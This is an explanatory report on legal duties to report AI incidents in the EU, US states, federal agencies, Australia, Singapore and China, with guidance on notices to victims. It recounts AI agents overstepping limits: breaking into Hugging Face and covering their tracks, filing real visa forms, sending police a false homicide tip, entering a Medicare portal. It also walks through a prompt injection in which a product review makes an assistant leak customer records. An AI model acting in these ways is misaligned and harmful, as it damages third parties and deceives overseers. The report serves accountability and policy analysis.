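Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule can hinder containment. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files, so an ordinary rollback could break the rule. But the provider does not have to wait for the authorities' permission. Once it has preserved the evidence, it can send them a short notice and roll back.

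Providers of AI used in electricity or water supply, or in medical devices, only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, because another law already covers these providers. The Commission gives the example of a system that rations electricity and systematically cuts off low-income areas. Providers of AI in lifts or toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the law for their product.

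The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main duties, which include having a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Breaches of Article 73 itself are not on the list for that maximum, so the penalty for a late report depends largely on national law.

These reporting rules probably don't bind anyone yet. The Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026 when it released its draft for comment, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), from the European Parliament and Council, then amended the Act because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk obligations, including the logging duties, now start in December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months according to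 *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

Article 73 is better read as taking effect on the later dates, because it has nothing to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in force. Someone could still argue that it took effect in August 2026, because it is in the Act's chapter on monitoring after release, not the chapter on high-risk systems.

The Commission's guidance was still a draft in May 2026, six months after comments closed. Several of its lists end in an ellipsis where the Commission meant to add examples, and the Commission has put off explaining the overlap with other laws. Providers can use the draft to write their procedures, but the 24-hour limits could change.

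### Article 55: the largest general-purpose models

The duty on model providers is already in force. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

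The Act requires the provider to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days. They run from the moment the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Event | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
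| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

While the incident remains unresolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, reports should give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the provider's response and what it recommends the authorities do. They should also include a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in monitoring, such as near-misses, which do not trigger a report by themselves.

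The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, and signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. A provider that hasn't signed must still submit the report and show in some other way that it did so promptly.

Counting the deadline from when a provider becomes aware of an incident is fair to a provider that could not have known sooner, but it also allows reports long after the incident. Anthropic did not discover Claude Opus 4.6's January 2026 break-in until August. Under the Code, a report within five days of that discovery would have been on time, even though the attack had happened seven months earlier. The deadlines therefore achieve little unless the provider also searches its records, and the Act sets no schedule for such searches.

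The Article 55 duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the duty up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to fines for giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's formal questions.

### Other reporting clocks

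For most companies that build on someone else's model, the AI Act is less urgent than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and three cybersecurity laws, which have shorter reporting deadlines and apply whether or not AI was involved.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company that decides why and how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Missing details as they emerge |
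| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices for the EU market | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix exists, or for an incident one month after the second report |
| NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | A significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report one month after the second |
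| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major IT incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after the first report; final report one month after the second |

GDPR reports go to the data protection authority, and DORA reports go to the financial supervisor. NIS2 reports go to the national computer emergency team or another competent authority. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report through an online platform to both the national computer emergency team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

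The retailer will most often have to report incidents under the GDPR. If hidden text in a review makes the assistant send a shopper's address to an attacker, the retailer has a personal data breach. If staff become aware of it at 5 pm on a Friday, the report is due by 5 pm on Monday, because weekends count. A model supplier that processes the data on the retailer's behalf has to tell the retailer "without undue delay". The contract should replace that phrase with a number of hours, because the retailer cannot report a breach it hasn't heard about. Missing the deadline can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover.

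The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They may cover the retailer's phone app and any remote processing it depends on, but normally not a chat window on a website. A flaw becomes reportable when an attacker exploits it. If a tester finds that the refund tool accepts another customer's order number, the retailer can repair the flaw without reporting it, as long as no attacker has used it.

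These laws would probably not require anyone to report the split $400 refund, because no personal data escaped, no attacker exploited a flaw, and the harm was at most a small sum of money. So an agent can get around its operator's limits without anyone in the EU being legally required to report it.

One event can also trigger several reporting deadlines. If an attacker extracts account details through a bank's chatbot, the bank may have to report to its financial supervisor within hours and to the data protection authority within 72 hours, on different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under several of these laws. The same proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limit the duty to breaches that put people at high risk. It is separate from the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026. Unless they have confirmed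 that the proposal is law, companies should keep following the 72-hour deadline and reporting to each authority separately.

### The first enforcement test

The AI Office's first cases were the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests. According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them publicly. The officials would consider whether a more formal follow-up was necessary.

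The Code gives companies five days to report a cyberattack. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents between 19 and 21 July and announced it by the 21st, so it met the deadline if it told the EU authorities before the announcement. Anthropic found its first suspicious transcripts on 23 July and published on the 30th, so a report made "before publication" could have met or missed the deadline.

At that point the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Its powers to compel answers and impose fines began on 2 August. Late that month the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving a request did not mean that a company had broken the law.

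On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, said the Office had judged the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. It is unclear whether this was a new step. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of models in use, and she later described the August requests in much the same terms.

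On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen described these questions to reporters in Lisbon, according to the Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission did not have a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. An investigation was a possible next step, but she announced no finding of a breach and no fine.

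The Commission has difficulty partly because companies decide for themselves what is serious enough to report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not quite clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

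Even a complete report would depend on the company's own account. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. The Commission can ask better questions, as it did in November, but that was nearly four months after the attack.

### Whether the attack was reportable

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The main argument against a duty to report is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The attack happened during an internal test, mostly through a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) notes that Europe's rules may not cover that model. Hennis (2026) also doubts that the Act required the report in *OpenAI Filed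 A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it poorly fits agents that accidentally escape and break into another company's servers. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry says the law leaves unclear how incidents during development should be treated, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*.

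Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue instead that the attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial, which supports their view. If only the research model had taken part, it would have been much harder to argue that the exemption did not apply. Future incidents may involve only unreleased models, because laboratories test their most capable agents before release.

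A second problem is that the incident may not have caused any of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Nobody died, no infrastructure was irreversibly disrupted, and under the Commission's draft test the property was not seriously harmed, because Hugging Face could go on using it. A large leak of personal data might have counted as a breach of fundamental rights, but private code is a weaker case. The Code of Practice avoids this problem because, unlike Article 3(49), it lists cyberattacks as a separate category. Article 3(49) also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft and refers providers to the Code and to separate guidelines on general-purpose models.

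The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and this affects the EU market. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that cycle begins with the main training run, long before release.

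Neither the guidelines nor the official's remark to a reporter binds a court. The guidelines leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU, and the remark carries even less weight. The guidelines matter in practice because the Commission decides whether to open a case, and it would struggle to fine a company for following its published advice. The Commission's position makes sense as policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale. As an interpretation of the Act, it is convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol but doubtful for the research model.

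A provider that is unsure whether to report an incident has good reason to do so. According to act legal, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. An unnecessary report takes a few days of staff time, while failing to file a required one can lead to a fine of 3 per cent of turnover. The retailer does not have to file such a report for the supplier's model, and the Act does not entitle it to see the supplier's report. Its contract should require the supplier to send a copy, with other customers' details removed, whenever a reported incident involves a model that the assistant uses.

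## Reporting incidents to authorities in the United States and other countries

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. A few states require the companies that train the largest models to report the worst incidents, and older federal and state rules cover exposed personal data and events that matter to investors. In October 2026 the White House also demanded immediate disclosure but named no penalty for companies that don't comply. The retailer will mostly deal with the rules on personal data, because the state laws on AI incidents apply to companies like its model supplier.

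### State laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the same company. The threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

These companies must report every "critical safety incident". The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

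1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

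A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

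Stolen weights or a loss of control are therefore reportable if even one person is injured, while a catastrophic risk involves harm on a much larger scale. Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. The law does not define "loss of control" or specify how much the risk must increase to be "material", so the developer judges both first.

According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm. The whistleblower part of the same law has a slightly wider definition that also covers stolen weights that lead only to property damage.

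The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be short, since the state's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section. Members of the public can file reports too. The retailer probably won't learn from California that its supplier had an incident, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

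New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, signed on 27 March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register before the law takes effect. Infobae (2026) reports that the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. This makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off its determination.

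| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially the same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or can reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, in addition to the 72-hour report |
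| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives its reporting deadline as 72 hours and describes its definition of an incident as essentially the same as California's. Infobae reports that SB 315 also requires independent audits of compliance.

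The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic institutions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's law has neither limit and may apply to developers outside the state. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, which Davis Polk confirms for New York. But California's penalty applies only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

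For a company of that size, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas the maximum under the AI Act is at least 3 per cent. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that an earlier version of New York's law set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for repeated ones, and that the governor negotiated them down. An attempt to extend the deadline to as many as 15 days failed.

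A penalty's small size matters less if companies expect to be caught, but California has no systematic way to check whether they comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits address this weakness, although an auditor can only examine incidents that left a record.

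### Three real events

California's definitions are narrow, as the table shows by applying them to three events from 2026. All three happened after SB 53 took effect. The table assumes that each model was large enough to count as a frontier model. The results would probably be the same in New York and Illinois.

| Event | Did the developer lose control? | Was anyone hurt? | Did the model deceive its developer? | Reportable? |
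|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | No | Arguably | Unclear |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | Yes, in part | No | Nothing reported | No |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | No | Eight people died | Nothing reported | No |

The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to being a reportable incident under SB 53. The law has no general exemption for research before release, so OpenAI could not have relied on the main argument it has in Europe. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents' attempts to cover their tracks could count as deception, and the exception for evaluations may not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

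The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because about 700 agents got past their developer's network controls and attacked a company together. However, the agents were after material for a test, and nothing they did came near the scale the law describes. A developer in this position should report, because filing a brief confidential form takes little effort and a court might later disagree with the developer's reading of the law.

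In the second event, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Hoefer considers the event very similar to what the federal agencies define as a control incident. It is not reportable under state law, because nobody was hurt and the model apparently deceived nobody at Anthropic.

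People died at Tumbler Ridge, and the shooter had used ChatGPT, a released product. But ChatGPT remained under OpenAI's control, and a person carried out the attack. Even if the chatbot gave advice on guns, as later reports allege, the definition of catastrophic risk does not include guns among its weapons, and it requires more victims than there were in this attack.

For example, an incident would clearly qualify if an agent built on a frontier model escaped its developer's control, changed the settings on a hospital's drug pumps and injured a patient. None of the three events combines a loss of control with an injury in this way.

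### Whether the triggers are too narrow

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout by an agent has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. If so, the laws would not have required a report of any of the incidents that made legislators worry about agents in 2026. The federal practices of October 2026 have a wider definition, but reporting under them is voluntary. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The practices also invite reports of near-misses, which he argues can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

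The main objection to a wider trigger is that authorities would receive more reports than they could read. The European Commission interpreted the AI Act more narrowly for this reason, and the arithmetic supports the concern. If the retailer's assistant handles a million conversations a day and splits a refund in one of every 10,000, that one company would report 100 control incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. Authorities would learn nothing new from almost all of them.

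This is a good argument against reporting every control incident, but a weaker one against reporting those in which an agent enters someone else's systems without permission. According to the Mitiga executive, roughly 30 cases were disclosed in four months, and about half of incidents reached an outside party. That suggests about 15 such reports in that period, which a small office could handle. Developers could report the remaining control incidents as a quarterly count and give details only of new types.

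Requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents would not help with incidents they have not noticed, because the state deadlines, like the EU's, do not limit how long detection may take. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September and told the department in early October. Even if the event had been reportable, New York's 72-hour reporting period would have started more than two months after the tip.

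### What federal law requires

No single federal law covers disclosure of dangerous behaviour by AI models, as CNA explained in a Reuters article of 16 September 2026. A company that discovers such behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell anyone unless the event also exposes data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The four days start when the company determines that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must make that decision without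 unreasonable delay.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agent broke into another company but left the developer's systems unharmed, the rule might not apply to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic were both unlisted at the time of the summer's incidents, though Anthropic filed for a listing in October.

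Several industries have their own deadlines, which apply whether or not AI was involved:

- Banks must tell their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred.
- Hospitals and health insurers must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of unsecured health records. If it affects 500 people or more, they must tell the federal health department in the same period.
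- Financial companies other than banks must tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained the unencrypted data of at least 500 customers. This group includes shops that issue their own credit cards, so it could include the retailer.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. For example, it could pursue a company that advertises its assistant as secure while concealing a known weakness.

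All 50 states require companies to notify people affected by certain breaches of personal data, and many also require a report to a state authority. These laws usually apply only if the data includes a person's name together with a sensitive item, such as a social security number, a driving licence number or a payment card number with its security code. Names, home addresses and past orders are usually not enough. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so a leak can be reportable in Germany but not in Ohio.

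Congress is considering wider duties. CNA describes one bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another proposal would give developers a "duty of care" and let the Commerce Secretary ask them for evidence that they take precautions. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

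### The White House's demand for disclosure

The visa applications led to the strongest federal statement so far. Anthropic told the State Department about them on 8 October 2026. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued a statement through Axios. It said that AI companies had to disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step.

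RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. It also expected companies to compensate those harmed and to cooperate with federal and state police. But both accounts note that the statement set no penalties, and neither names a law that gives the Force the power to impose the duty. A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one, so it would need an existing or new statute that covers such reports.

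The process that followed has been mostly voluntary:

- In mid-October, at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report incidents.
- On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices, including channels for reports to the three agencies. A week after the White House had called disclosure mandatory, its own agencies described these practices as voluntary.
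- In November the Force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.
- By early December, after a meeting with the government, AI companies had committed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz (2026) reports that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping the accord they signed in September.

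A frontier developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The government has other ways to apply pressure, as it showed in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5. It is less clear whether the demand covers deployers. Aydogan's account refers to all AI companies, and a retailer that built an assistant on someone else's model may or may not count as one. The retailer can reasonably wait for Michael's process to settle this, and meanwhile make sure that its supplier knows whom to call.

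The federal process could eventually replace the state reports. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent. Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. The October statement sets no such standards, so developers cannot yet substitute it for a state report.

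### Australia, Singapore and China

Australia reviewed its rules after OpenAI took until mid-September 2026 to report that one of its agents had entered a government Medicare portal in June. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Press reports disagreed about what it had decided. The headline in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) said Australia would require AI incident reporting, while UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises the Guardian, said it would only consider doing so.

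Recommendation 3 of Australia's AI review, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and incidents caused by agents. By accepting it, the government agreed only to consider such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the review created no new duty and set no start date.

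Australian ministers announced a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the Medicare incident would have broken the proposed law.

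The review also recommends that officials consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A parliamentary committee then published 46 recommendations of its own, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. These do not change the law either (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). A mandatory reporting duty in Australia is therefore likely, but its deadline and trigger are still unknown.

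Singapore has asked for immediate notice of AI incidents, but the request is not legally binding. For a company like the retailer, the binding deadline is in Singapore's data protection law. A company must notify the data protection commission within three calendar days of assessing that a breach is notifiable, meaning it affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm.

China's general cybersecurity rules, which have applied since 1 November 2025, set some of the shortest reporting deadlines anywhere. A company that operates a network or provides services over one must report any incident rated "relatively major" or worse to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. For critical infrastructure, the limit is one hour. An incident reaches the "relatively major" level if it leaks the personal data of one million people or causes a direct financial loss of 5 million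 yuan, about $700,000. The company must also file a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

Generative AI providers in China that find their service has produced illegal material must also stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They may therefore have to report a forbidden answer that harmed nobody, though China's reporting rules may not cover an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions.

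### One leak, two continents

Suppose hidden instructions in a product review make a retailer's AI assistant send 4,000 customers' records to an attacker. 1,800 of the customers live in the EU and 2,200 in the United States, including 900 in California and 600 in New York. The records contain names, home addresses and orders. The American customers' records also contain driving licence numbers, which the retailer collects to prevent refund fraud. Staff confirm the leak at 9 am on Monday 11 January 2027.

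| Rule | What starts the clock | Latest date | Who hears from the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, only if the flaw is in a covered product such as the phone app | Awareness that an attacker is exploiting it | Tuesday 12 January, 9 am | National computer emergency team and ENISA |
| GDPR | Awareness of the breach | Thursday 14 January, 9 am | Data protection authority |
| SEC rule, only if the retailer is listed in the US and the incident is material | The decision that it is material, here on Friday 15 January | Friday 22 January | Investors |
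| New York breach law | Discovery | 10 February | Affected residents, the Attorney General and other state agencies |
| California breach law, notice to customers | Discovery | 10 February | Affected residents |
| California breach law, report to the state | The notice to customers, if more than 500 residents are affected | 15 days after that notice, so 25 February at the latest | Attorney General |

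The SEC date allows for a public holiday on Monday 18 January. A large retailer would probably find the loss of 4,000 records immaterial and so would not file. The remaining 700 American customers live in other states, each with its own deadline, so the retailer has to sort the list by place of residence to know how many reports it must make. If it issues its own credit card, it may also have to tell the FTC by 10 February.

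The model's developer has fewer duties. If the attacker took records that the developer was storing for the retailer, the developer's duty under the GDPR is to tell the retailer. If the developer noticed the leak on Friday 8 January but told the retailer only on Monday, the retailer's 72 hours would still normally start on Monday under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, though the developer might have to explain the delay.

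In this example, however, the attacker took the records through the retailer's product, so the developer probably had no data breach of its own. The developer also has nothing to report under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer. Those laws do not cover the retailer because it is not a frontier developer.

The AI Act's rules on serious incidents probably do not apply either, because the refund assistant is not high-risk and a leak of 1,800 Europeans' addresses is unlikely to count as a large-scale interference with fundamental rights. The leak is also not a control incident, because an attacker directed the assistant. The developer may still want to tell the Super Intelligence Force, which according to Hoefer is broadly interested in hacks and jailbreaks of advanced models.

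If the data did not include driving licence numbers, most of the American breach laws would not apply, but the GDPR report would still be due on Thursday. To find out which rules apply, staff need to know which fields the assistant sent and where each customer lives. If the traces do not contain this information, the retailer can send the European authority an incomplete first report and add details later. In the United States, it may have to notify everyone who could have been affected, or risk leaving out people it was required to tell.

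## Telling affected organisations, users and the public

Reports to authorities are mostly confidential, so the operator must separately warn the people an incident has harmed. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs evidence and a contact immediately, because it may have a flaw to fix and logs that will soon expire. Users need to know what data a stranger now has and what to do about it, and the public needs an account that outsiders can check.

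### What a notice should contain

| | Affected organisation | User | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What did your agent do on our systems, and how did it get in? | What does someone know about me? | What happened, and who can confirm it? |
| Special contents | Times, network addresses, commands, files read or changed | Types of data, likely misuse, steps to take | Number of cases, how the company searched for them, causes |
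| Timing | The same day, with the facts so far | When the operator knows whose data leaked and which | After the private notices, and after a fix if details would help attackers |
| Route | A named person, who confirms receipt | A direct message | A web page with dated corrections |

Whoever receives it, a notice should also cover these points:

- What happened, in a first sentence that names who or what did it.
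- When it happened and when the operator found out.
- What the operator has ruled out, and how.
- What it still doesn't know.
- What it has done so far.
- What the reader should do now.
- Who can answer questions, and when the next update will come.

Operators often write that they "found no evidence" of some harm. This is reassuring only if they had records that would have shown the harm. A retailer with complete traces can write that it checked every message its assistant sent, but one that deleted its traces after 30 days should admit that it can't tell whether the harm occurred.

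The law sets some of the contents of notices to users. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people directly if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. It must describe the breach in plain language and give a contact, the likely consequences and the measures it has taken. California prescribes five headings. The example service could use them for the leak of January 2027, in which hidden text in a product review made the assistant send out 4,000 customers' records. This draft is for its American customers:

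> **What happened.** On 7 January a stranger hid instructions in a product review on our website. Our shopping assistant followed them and sent that person the records of 4,000 customers, including yours. **What information was involved.** The assistant sent your name, home address, past orders and driver's license number. It cannot open passwords or card numbers, so it did not send those. **What we are doing.** We confirmed the leak on 11 January and stopped the assistant from reading reviews that day. We do not yet know whether anyone has used the records. **What you can do.** Someone could try to open an account in your name. You can ask each credit bureau to freeze your file for free. Be suspicious of callers who know what you ordered. We will not call or e-mail you to ask for a password. **For more information.** You can call us on [number] between 8 am and 8 pm. We will post an update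 on 19 January, even if we have found nothing new.

The sentence about passwords is based on what the assistant can open, which is a stronger basis than a lack of evidence. The notice leaves out the wording of the hidden instructions because customers don't need it and another attacker could copy it.

### Measuring the delay

A company that takes months to tell anyone about an incident may have been slow to notice it or slow to report it. These problems have different remedies, so the delay should be split into two intervals, from event to detection and from detection to notification. The table does this for four cases from 2026, all of which happened in training or testing. The Medicare dates are Australian.

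| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic model's false homicide tip | 18 July | About 28 September | 7 October | About 72 days | About 9 days |
| Anthropic model's first visa form | May | Late September | 8 October | 4 to 5 months | About 10 days |
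| Anthropic model's other 19 visa forms | August | Late September | 8 October | 4 to 8 weeks | About 10 days |

The Medicare notice came after 83 days and the homicide notice after 81. (The often-quoted 84 days for Medicare counts from 18 June, the American date, to the Australian date of the notice.) OpenAI knew about its case for about a third of the delay, and Anthropic for only about a ninth, so Anthropic mainly needs better monitoring, while OpenAI also needs a rule that tells staff when to notify, and whom.

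The detection date is the easiest date to get wrong, or to choose to one's advantage. If an engineer notices strange traffic in June and a manager confirms the incident in August, counting from August makes the company look quick to notify and hides the months in which it overlooked a warning. The operator should log the first alert or remark as well as the confirmation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the break-ins the company disclosed in July. The letter asks again whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Without answers, outsiders can't judge the first interval in that case.

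### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of the company's public products. It was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

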